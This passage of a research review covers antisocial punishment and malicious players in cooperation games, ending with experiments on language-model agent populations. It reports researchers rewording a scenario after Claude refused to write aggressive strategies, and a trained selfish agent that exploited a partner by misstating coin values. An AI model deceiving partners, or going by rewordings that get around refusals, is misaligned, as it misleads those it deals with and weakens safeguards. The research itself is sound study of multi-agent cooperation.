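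Cooperation was lower where antisocial punishment was more common. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 29% of the tokens in the least cooperative city to 90% in the most cooperative one. Without it, they ranged from about 25% to 58%. In some cities, the option to punish did not increase cooperation.

Part of the reason is how free-riders reacted to punishment. In most cities, below-average contributors who were punished gave more in the next round. The increase per deduction point was smaller where antisocial punishment was more common, with a correlation of −0.87 across the 16 cities. If people expect to be punished even when they contribute, they have less reason to start contributing. They may also feel less ashamed of giving little, though Herrmann and colleagues could not tell the two explanations apart.

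Revenge explains some of the antisocial punishment. Across the whole sample, people who had received more deduction points in one round punished contributors more in the next. The relationship was clear in seven cities, weak in two and uncertain in the other seven. Because punishers were anonymous, people who wanted revenge had to guess who had punished them, and high contributors were the most likely suspects.

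Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak, but this correlation does not establish causation. When Philippsen and colleagues controlled the level of cooperation in an experiment, high cooperation led to more antisocial punishment, the opposite of the pattern across cities. They suggest that low cooperation in some societies may result from antisocial punishment rather than cause it.

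Other evidence also suggests that the effect of punishment depends on the setting. The review *Punishment* reports a meta-analysis of 18 societies by Balliet and Van Lange, in which the option to punish raised cooperation more in wealthy, high-trust societies. The meta-analysis also found signs that studies with positive results are more likely to be published. Most of the studies with positive results prevented the targets of punishment from retaliating.

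Antisocial punishment reduces the collective payoff more than defection does. Switching to defection in the 2024 prisoner's dilemma lowers the total by 2, while each deduction point lowers it by 4, taking 3 from the target and 1 from the punisher. An agent that values its own payoff minus *b* times another's should therefore punish when *b* is above one third, even if it gains nothing later. An anti-utilitarian agent gains 4 from every point it receives or assigns to any target.

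### Whether sanctions survive antisocial punishment

Early evolutionary models of punishment let players punish only defectors. The most influential version is the optional public goods game, which *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* describes. Players can stay out of the game, becoming "loners" who receive a fixed payoff. This is more than they would get by playing if nobody contributed, but less than they would get from widespread cooperation. The option to leave lets cooperation recover after a collapse, and punishing defectors can then help sustain it.

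Rand and Nowak allowed every kind of punishment in this game. A player can cooperate, defect or stay out, and separately decides whether to punish cooperators, defectors and those who stay out, which makes 24 strategies. Punishment no longer increased cooperation, and natural selection favoured substantial antisocial punishment over a wide range of conditions, according to the summary in *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff*. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) adds that cooperation returned to its level without punishment.

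According to *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025), most of the antisocial punishers in that model are loners who stay out and then punish contributors. This protects them from invasion by cooperators. As a made-up example, suppose that in a group of five, loners earn 1 point for staying out, while participants split three times what they contribute in total. If there are three peaceful loners and two cooperators who contribute 1 point each, the cooperators earn 2 each, so others have reason to copy them. Now suppose each loner pays 0.1 per cooperator to take 0.5 away from that cooperator. The cooperators are left with 0.5 each and the loners with 0.8, so cooperation cannot get started.

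Loners that punish contributors resemble jokers, since both stay out of the project and damage it. But cooperators can replace jokers if the damage is small enough, which restores cooperation in the joker cycle. The loners prevent this step by punishing anyone who contributes, and doing so doesn't reduce their payoff while nobody contributes.

Later models describe conditions under which sanctions work again. For instance, some players may free-ride on antisocial punishment by letting others punish the cooperators. In the example, a loner that did this would earn 1 instead of 0.8. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017) examines this in a game where players interact only with their neighbours. Some cooperators and some defectors punish the opposite type, and the rest punish nobody. Defectors who punish nobody form a layer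 around the punishing cooperators, separating them from the punishing defectors. This protection needs a spatial structure, so it would not help in a population where anyone may meet anyone.

*The evolution of punishing institutions* (2020) and *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (Salahshour, 2021) offer another solution, in which punishment is itself a public good. Players first play the public goods game and then a public punishing game with a common pool for punishment. In this model, punishment and cooperation evolved together even when antisocial punishers were present, and without a network or an option to leave.

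García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, are more cautious about shared punishment. They also allowed all possible strategies, and found that coordinated punishment can emerge from individual interactions but has limited stability. Players who can coordinate to punish defectors may also be able to coordinate to punish cooperators, which can undermine cooperation.

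The effect of punishment also depends on how the group's return is determined. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) reports experiments in Southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is common. In the usual game, where the return depends on the sum of contributions, antisocial punishment reduced cooperation. In a second game, where the return depends on the lowest contribution, participants punished less, and punishment raised contributions substantially. Everyone has a stronger interest in raising the lowest contribution in the second game, which may explain why similar participants used punishment more effectively there.

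These results suggest that sanctions can sometimes work even when players can punish cooperators. But each result depends on a specific feature, such as fixed neighbours, a common pool or a project that needs everyone. Punishers in the models can also change their strategy when it becomes unprofitable. A learner that is rewarded for harm would keep punishing however much of its own payoff it lost, so the argument that antisocial punishers eventually undercut one another would not apply to it.

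### Malicious traffic

Computer scientists have studied destructive players mainly in congestion games. In these games, each player chooses a route through a network, and the delay on each link rises with the number of players who use it. Selfish players try to minimise their own delay, while malicious players try to maximise everyone else's, as in an attack that overloads a web server.

Two roads connect the same two places. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road's travel time in hours equals the share of drivers who use it, so it takes half an hour if half the drivers choose it. The average journey is shortest, at 45 minutes, when traffic splits evenly. Selfish drivers all take the narrow road because it is never slower than the wide one, so every journey takes an hour.

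If 10% of the drivers turn malicious, they take the narrow road, because that is where they can slow others down. Selfish drivers would have taken the same road, so the malice does not lengthen the other drivers' one-hour trip.

*The Effect of Malice on Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games* (Chakrabarty, Karande and Sangwan, 2009) proved a general version of this result for any number of parallel links whose delays are constant or increase linearly with traffic. A planner routes most of the traffic to minimise its total delay, while a malicious player controls a share α and tries to maximise that delay. The malicious player has no better strategy than to route its traffic selfishly.

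They measured the harm by the cost of malice, which is the average delay of the planner's traffic divided by the lowest possible average delay when the planner controls all the traffic. On parallel links of this kind, the cost of malice never exceeds 1 + α/2, and it never exceeds 4/3 however large α is. In the two-road example, a planner that controls 90% of the traffic would send half of it down each road. Its drivers would average 46.5 minutes instead of 45, an increase of about 3.3%, which is within the 5% limit.

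The limit disappears when malicious drivers can use routes that no selfish driver would take. Suppose there are ten identical roads, and the travel time on each, in hours, equals the share of all drivers using it. Selfish drivers spread out evenly and need 0.1 hours, or six minutes. If short connections then let drivers travel along all ten roads, one after another, selfish drivers ignore this detour because it takes ten times as long. But if 10% of drivers are malicious and take it, each road carries that 10% plus another 9% who are selfish, so a selfish driver's journey takes 0.19 hours, or more than 11 minutes.

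Here the malicious drivers lengthen their own journeys to hurt others. Chakrabarty and colleagues give a similar example where the cost of malice grows in proportion to the number of links.

### Two definitions of the price of malice

Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2008), in *Congestion Games with Malicious Players*, defined the price of malice as the rate at which delays increase when a small share of selfish traffic turns malicious. If D(ε) is the delay for selfish traffic when a share ε is malicious, then

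price of malice = [D(ε) − D(0)] / [ε D(0)], as ε approaches 0.

A price of 2 means that if 1% of the traffic becomes malicious, the delay for the rest grows by about 2%. With the wide and narrow roads, the price is 0. With ten roads and the detour, 10% malicious traffic adds 90% to the delay, so the price is 9. In general, *k* identical roads with a detour through all of them give a price of *k* − 1. The harm therefore depends on the structure of the network as well as the number of malicious players.

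Babaioff and colleagues also asked whether malicious drivers do more damage by acting together. They compared one player that controls all the malicious traffic with countless independent malicious drivers. The two do equal damage when each additional car adds no more delay than the one before. Otherwise, the single player can do more damage by moving all its traffic between routes at random, so that the selfish drivers can't predict which route it will take.

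An earlier definition, by Moscibroda and colleagues, takes the worst possible ratio of actual to optimal cost with malicious players and divides it by the worst possible ratio without them. Babaioff and colleagues objected that the two worst cases may come from different networks, so the result might not describe what would happen if some players in a given network turned malicious.

*Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (Gairing, 2008) uses a similar ratio for games with a finite number of players. Each player is malicious with some probability, and players don't know which of the others are malicious. Without malice, the average cost for selfish players with straight-line delays is at most 2.5 times the lowest possible. If every player has the same probability of being malicious, the worst-case ratio lies between Δ + 2 and Δ + (3 + √(5 + 4Δ))/2, where Δ is the expected number of malicious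 players. The last column of the table divides these bounds by 2.5.

| Expected malicious players | Worst cost relative to the optimum | Price of malice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 4 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| 5 | 7 to 9 | 2.8 to 3.6 |
| 11 | 13 to 16 | 5.2 to 6.4 |

The harm depends on the number of malicious players, not their share of the population. Five among 1,000 are enough for the bounds in the second row, again because a malicious player may use many links at once, while a selfish player uses as few as it can. These bounds are worst cases, and the harm in an ordinary network could be much smaller.

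Malicious players can also prevent behaviour from stabilising. Suppose one selfish and one malicious driver choose between two identical roads. The selfish driver wants a road to himself and the malicious driver wants to be on the same road as him, so one of them always has a reason to switch. Inequality-seeking and equality-seeking agents conflict in the same way. Gairing proved that it is computationally hard even to decide whether a given game with malicious players has a stable set of fixed routes.

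### When malicious players help

The price of malice can be negative, which Babaioff and colleagues call the windfall of malice. They illustrate it with a three-player prisoner's dilemma that has a third move, inspecting. An inspector lowers its own payoff and that of anyone who defects.

A three-player example shows how a malicious player can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. Each cooperator loses 1 point and gives 3 to each of the other two players. An inspector contributes nothing, loses some points, and removes 2 points from each defector and half a point from each cooperator. Selfish players never inspect, so three of them all defect and earn 0. If one player is malicious and inspects while the other two cooperate, each cooperator earns 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. Switching to defection would earn only 3 − 2 = 1, so both keep cooperating. The combined payoff of these two players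 rises from 0 to 3.

The malicious player does not intend this. When the other two players cooperate, each of them earns 1.5 if the malicious player inspects, 2 if it defects and 5 if it cooperates, so inspecting does the most immediate harm.

The windfall depends on the malicious player being short-sighted. Babaioff and colleagues assume that it maximises harm given what the others currently do, without considering how they will respond. A malicious player that looked ahead would defect, and the other two would then defect as well, earning 0 each instead of 1.5. Learners whose updates do not account for how others later respond to their moves, like those in the 2024 experiment, are therefore more likely to produce a windfall than agents that can plan.

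Gairing gives a traffic example. Three players each choose between a short route with two links and a longer one with three, and the delay on each link equals the number of players who use it. If all three take their short routes, nobody shares a link and each has a delay of 2. If all three take their long routes, they share links and each has a delay of 5. No player can then reduce their delay by switching alone, because on the short route they would share links with the other two and still have a delay of 5.

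Suppose each player is malicious with a small probability *p*. A malicious player uses all six links, which adds to the delay on each. This hurts players on long routes more, because they use three links instead of two. When all selfish players take their long routes, each expects a delay of 5 + 4*p* if it stays and 5 + *p* if it switches, so it switches. The only stable outcome is that all selfish players take their short routes, with an expected delay of 2 + 4*p*. When *p* is 10%, this delay is 2.4, compared with 5 when there are no malicious players and everyone takes the long route.

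The improvement is relative to the worst stable outcome. Players who were already using their short routes had a delay of 2, and the same risk of malice raises it to 2.4. Malice helps in this example only by moving players out of a bad arrangement, which a small toll on every link could also do. Gairing showed that in games with straight-line delays, the delay in the worst stable outcome can be at most 2.5 times as high without malicious players as with them.

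If the benefit comes from the threat of malice, a group might gain it without any actual malice. *Fear in Mediation* explores this with a mediator, a trusted party that proposes an action to each player. In one crowding game, a mediator achieved a better result than any Nash equilibrium, even though malicious players would not have helped. But in a large class of games, including the congestion games in which Babaioff and colleagues found a windfall, no mediator can improve on the best equilibrium selfish players could reach by themselves.

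## Populations of language-model agents

A large language model can play a social dilemma as soon as it has read the rules, without first playing thousands of rounds to learn Q-values. It already has tendencies from its training, which often favour cooperation, so researchers who want a selfish or hostile agent have to steer existing behaviour.

### Prompts, written strategies and training

The simplest way to make a language-model agent anti-social is with a prompt, a written instruction that the model reads before it acts. An agent prompted to defect can do so from the first round, whereas a Q-learner must learn from experience that defection earns it more reward. However, the same prompt can lead to different behaviour in different models.

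Researchers can also ask a model for a complete strategy and have a model turn it into code. The code can respond to other players' moves but doesn't improve with experience. Researchers can read the strategy before using it and then run thousands of games with little computation.

Training is the method closest to Q-learning. The agent plays many games, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that moves with high rewards become more likely. The designer can choose any reward, as with a Q-learner, but the model already tends to choose some moves over others, whereas a Q-learner starts with no information about which moves are better.

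Most experiments give agents aggressive or selfish aims. With an aggressive prompt, the model decides what aggression means, so the agent differs from the aggressive agents of the 2024 experiment, which earn a reward for every defection. A selfish prompt instructs the agent to put its own payoff first. Neither prompt includes an instruction to make others worse off, and no experiment below uses one. The nearest earlier case is the mildly hostile player in Port of Mars, at an angle of −15°. It is therefore still unknown how models behave in these games when given an openly spiteful or malicious aim.

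In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) told five of 104 agents to defect persistently in a five-round prisoner's dilemma, making them close to fixed defectors. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the cooperation rate was 83.0%, compared with 95.4% in a population without them.

Part of the difference arises because the rate includes the defectors' own moves. If the other 99 agents had kept cooperating 95.4% of the time, the overall rate would have been 90.8%. The actual rate was 83.0%, so they must have cooperated only about 87% of the time. Retaliation could explain some of this decline. If pairs formed at random and ordinary agents defected only against the five defectors, apart from their usual lapses, the overall rate would be about 86%. The actual rate was about three points lower, which suggests that some ordinary agents also cooperated less with one another,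 though these figures are averages over only three runs.

### Aggressive strategies under selection

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each model produced 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies with each of three kinds of prompt:

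- The plain prompt described the game directly.
- The self-critique prompt also asked the model to criticise and revise its strategy.
- The story prompt disguised the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation.

Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academic researchers sharing their findings, so Willis and colleagues changed the setting to commercial engineering, which solved the problem. A model's earlier training can therefore limit which aims a prompt can give it.

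The cooperative and neutral strategies were nearly the same. Most started by cooperating and then played roughly tit for tat, while aggressive strategies usually started by defecting.

Aggression often hurt both players. With the plain prompt, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 2.09 points per round against cooperative ones, which earned 1.55. Two cooperative strategies playing each other earned 3.00 each. Playing aggressively against a cooperative partner therefore lowered an agent's own payoff by 0.91 points per round and its partner's by 1.45, which is the payoff pattern of spite, although the prompt did not include an instruction to be spiteful.

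Willis and colleagues then had players with different attitudes compete in populations of 12. Each player played a 1,000-round match against every other player, using a strategy picked at random from its attitude's set. A Moran process, which favours high earners, then replaced players one at a time until only one attitude was left. Some populations started with four players of each attitude, and others with eight aggressive players and two of each of the other attitudes. In half the conditions, noise reversed each move with 10% probability.

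Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models, running each condition 500 times instead of 100. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over, with ranges across the three prompts. If attitude made no difference to payoffs, the aggressive attitude would take over 33% of the time from the balanced start and 67% from the aggressive majority.

| Model | Balanced | Balanced, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
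|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 13–19% | 16–28% | 35–66% | 59–63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4–16% | 15–37% | 36–50% | 41–61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2–23% | 24–29% | 12–59% | 60–64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2–24% | 20–40% | 24–65% | 61–77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14–27% | 31–36% | 36–62% | 63–70% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2–12% | 14–31% | 22–46% | 52–66% |

Without noise, aggression never did better than chance. From the balanced start, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of newer model and prompt, and the neutral attitude did in the other two. Since those two attitudes behave so similarly, aggression's low success is more informative than which of them won.

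ChatGPT-4o's result of 66% with the plain prompt shows how being in the majority can protect aggressive strategies. Against aggressive opponents, aggressive strategies earned 1.81 and cooperative ones 1.55. When eight of the 12 players are aggressive, all three attitudes earn almost the same average payoff, about 1.94 per round. In a large population, aggressive players would break even only if they made up about 76% of the total. The threshold is lower among 12 players because of the small-population effect that can also favour spite.

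Noise increased the success of aggression in all but one of the 36 comparisons. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides exploitation, because a player can't tell whether a partner defected deliberately. Noise also disrupts cooperation between tit-for-tat players, which reduces the advantage of being cooperative. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the self-critique prompt, every pairing of attitudes earned between 1.95 and 2.24 points under noise, so attitude hardly affected payoffs. Aggression won 37% and 60% of the time from the two starting mixes, close to chance.

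Noise gave aggression an advantage in a few cases. When most agents started out aggressive, aggression won 77% and 73% of the time with two of the Gemini 2.5 Flash prompts, and 70% of the time with one of the Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts. Zúñiga Bolívar counts only the first two results as exceeding aggression's initial share.

Cooperation can survive even when aggressive strategies win. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earned 1.00 points against one another with the plain prompt but 2.43 with the self-critique prompt, not far below the 3 points for mutual cooperation. The self-critique strategies also won 23% of balanced populations without noise, compared with 2% for the plain-prompt strategies. Strategies labelled aggressive spread more easily when they cooperated more. GPT-5.4 Mini's plain-prompt strategies, which almost never cooperated, won only 2% of the time.

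Zúñiga Bolívar found larger differences between providers than between generations of the same provider's models. However, each newer model turned its own strategies into code, so differences in coding ability may have affected the results. The two Google models also differed considerably from each other. All results for a given model and prompt come from one set of 75 strategies.

### Selfish agents in groups of up to 256

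A player in a pair can retaliate against a partner who defects. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this possibility by using anonymous groups of 4, 16, 64 or 256, in which each agent saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each produced 512 strategies per game from selfish prompts and another 512 from "collective" prompts, which asked for concern for the group.

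The agents played 20 rounds of one of three games:

- In the public goods game, players contribute 1 point or nothing, and the multiplication factor is 2.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 points if at least half the group contributes. Those who don't contribute keep 1 extra point.
- In the common resource game, players take a large or a small share of a stock that grows back. If everyone takes the small share, the stock recovers completely. If everyone takes the large share at the start, nothing is left for later rounds.

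Willis and colleagues measured welfare on a scale from the lowest possible total payoff (0%) to the highest (100%). In the public goods game, welfare collapsed for Claude and GPT when only about 40% of the agents had collective prompts. With a selfish majority, welfare for GPT came close to the minimum. Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated more, so welfare stayed fairly high even when the whole group was selfish.

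In the collective risk game, welfare was highest when about half the group had collective prompts, because additional contributors gave up a point without helping anyone. The share needed for high welfare was about 40% for Claude, 45% for GPT and 50% for Gemini. In the common resource game, Gemini did well in groups of four whatever the mix, but in groups of 64 even its all-collective groups reached only 50%, so the label "collective" doesn't guarantee a strategy that works in a large group.

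In another experiment, 512 simulated users chose a model and an attitude for their agents and could copy users with higher payoffs. A user with the lowest possible payoff copied one with the highest 73% of the time, so imitation was only moderately sensitive to payoffs. Users rarely changed their choices at random. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations for the two group sizes tested.

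| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish users dominated all three games in groups of 64. The 23% in the collective risk game is no better than the score of about 24% that universal defection would produce. The minimum score in that game is even lower, because it occurs when contributors fall just short of the threshold and waste their points.

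Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to chance differences between groups. Some groups of four consist entirely of collective users, who earn so much that others copy them. Groups of 64 are nearly always mixed, and a selfish user earns more than the collective users in the same group.

Group size also changed the incentives. In the public goods game, contributing 1 point returns half a point to the contributor in a group of four but only about 0.03 points in a group of 64. The contributor's net loss therefore almost doubles. A fairer test of group size alone would keep this loss constant.

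### A commons with punishment

A selfish agent can help a group if the others are too cautious. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) simulated a fishery where agents had to catch enough to live on without exhausting the stock. After each catch, an agent could give up some of its own payoff to punish another. It then learned how others had done and voted on a rule for the group. A run ended as soon as the stock collapsed or any agent starved.

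Under the model's growth equation, the largest sustainable catch per round is about 5% of the lake's capacity at the low growth rate of 0.2 and about 15% at the high rate of 0.6. Agents must therefore limit their catch when growth is low, but they can starve if they limit it too much when growth is high.

Gupta and colleagues first tested simple rule-based agents, running each type of population 100 times. Altruistic populations lasted longest in the poor environment. In the rich environment, populations that were half altruistic and half selfish did best. They started with a wider range of catches, which gave agents more successful examples to copy. Cooperation declined rapidly when the researchers switched off punishment after 15 rounds.

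Short statements gave the language-model agents their aims, such as preserving the lake or catching as much as possible. Each condition had ten runs of up to 50 rounds. In the poor environment, altruistic populations of Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer than selfish ones, while populations of smaller models failed early whatever their aim.

In the rich environment, mixed populations of language-model agents did not consistently do best. Smaller models often survived longer when selfish, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved. The choice of model explained about 28% of the variation in survival time, while the mix of aims explained about 2%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that language-model agents stayed close to their initial aims because, unlike the rule-based agents, they did not directly copy one another's strategies.

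Removing parts of the simulation showed that learning from successful peers could also do harm. Populations that could vote but did not see their peers' results lasted 27 rounds on average, and the selfish populations among them lasted 38. Populations that saw their peers' results but could not vote averaged 18 rounds, and those that could do neither averaged 16. Selfish agents may have copied large catches that brought high returns briefly but could not be sustained.

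The benefit of mixing in selfish agents does not extend to anti-social ones, because a selfish agent benefits from keeping the stock alive, while an anti-utilitarian agent would do best if the stock collapsed. Punishment would not reliably stop such an agent. The language-model agents chose whom to punish, so a hostile agent could punish those who showed restraint, as some people do in public goods experiments.

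### Training agents to resist defectors

Ordinary reinforcement learning can remove a language model's cooperative tendencies. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families to maximise their own payoffs in three two-player games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the models initially earned more than the payoff for mutual defection, but their earnings gradually fell to that level. They also came to play greedily in the other two games.

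Piche and colleagues then used a method called Advantage Alignment. An advantage is the amount by which an action's expected total reward exceeds what the agent would expect from that situation on average. Ordinary training makes an action more likely when the agent's own advantage, A₁, is positive. Advantage Alignment instead uses

A₁ + βγ × A₂ × P,

where A₂ is the partner's advantage from the same round and P is a sum of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting for more. β sets the strength of the added term, and γ is the discount factor.

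Suppose an action loses the agent 1 point and gains its partner 3, and βγ is 1. If the agent has recently done well and P is 0.5, the sum is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so training makes the action more likely. If it has done badly and P is −0.5, the sum is −1 − 1.5 = −2.5, so training makes the action less likely. The added term works like a weight on the partner's payoff that is positive when the game has gone well for the agent and negative when it has gone badly, so the agent learns to be kind in the first case and spiteful in the second.

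Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with eight random starting points. In Trust-and-Split, one of their games, two players divide ten coins each round. Each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages about their private values and then say how many coins they want. Greedy agents learned from their own payoffs, while cooperators learned from the sum of both payoffs, like utilitarian agents. The table shows the average payoffs per round.

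| Pairing | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator and cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |
| Cooperator and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 | 68.1 |
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 | 83.2 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 | 56.2 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 | 82.0 |

Cooperators did best with one another but suffered most from greedy partners. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gained somewhat less from cooperation but were much better protected against greedy partners. They also exploited unconditional cooperators to some extent.

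The protection could change a selfish partner's behaviour. When Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish learner against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate. A selfish learner trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, learned to exploit its partner, sometimes by misstating which player valued the coins more.

Retaliation would not deter an anti-utilitarian partner, which benefits from it because it lowers the pair's combined score. A greedy agent and a cooperator earn 68.1 points together, compared with 56.2 for a greedy agent and an Advantage Alignment agent. Piche and colleagues tested only greedy opponents.

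The method was also unreliable. Two of the eight Qwen training runs ended in greedy behaviour, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo3 7B, failed and produced malformed text. The algorithm also requires the partner's advantages during training, but the finished agent does not need them.

### Changing the rules of the game

Changing the game can make cooperation worthwhile without retraining the agents. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared several ways of doing this in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Each agent's instructions were to maximise its own points, so all had selfish aims.

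In games played only once and without any added mechanism, the newer models defected nearly every time. The exception was GPT-4o, which cooperated in about half of its decisions, though less often in the public goods game. The cooperative tendencies that Willis and colleagues found in repeated games therefore do not carry over to selfish agents with no reason to expect future rewards.

The next table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is universal cooperation. The first column of results weights every model equally. The second shows the average after simulated selection, in which models with higher payoffs became more common.

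| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners, with each partner's record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Changing partners, with the records of their earlier partners too | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repeated play, mediators, contracts and the fuller reputation system can all support cooperation among rational players, provided that repeated games and reputations last long enough. In practice, the models used reputations poorly, cooperating less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with newcomers with no record. More information also reduced cooperation, perhaps because the models found the longer histories harder to use.

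The mediator can make a player's move for it, not just propose one. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the mediator cooperates if both players use it and defects if only one does. A player who uses the mediator gets 2 if the other player also uses it and 1 if the other player defects, so using it is never worse than defecting directly. An anti-utilitarian agent would refuse the mediator and defect, which would hold both payoffs at 1, but it could not exploit a player who used the mediator.

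Contracts let players agree on payments in advance. If anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the victim 2 points, the defector keeps only 1 point and does better by cooperating. The payment would not deter an anti-utilitarian agent from defecting, because transferring points leaves the total unchanged, but its victim would end up with 2 points, as much as from mutual cooperation. If the agent could reject the contract, it would, because the contract gives its partner a reason to cooperate.

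Contracts caused problems for some models even without hostile agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 with contracts, while the version of Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have received under universal cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice in this setting. This problem usually disappeared after selection, as models that occasionally defected became less common.

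The near-perfect results after selection depend on removing agents that earn too little. Anti-social agents would not be removed if their number were fixed, so the results for the equal mix are a better guide to such populations. Even these may be too optimistic, because every agent in the mix was trying to maximise its own points.
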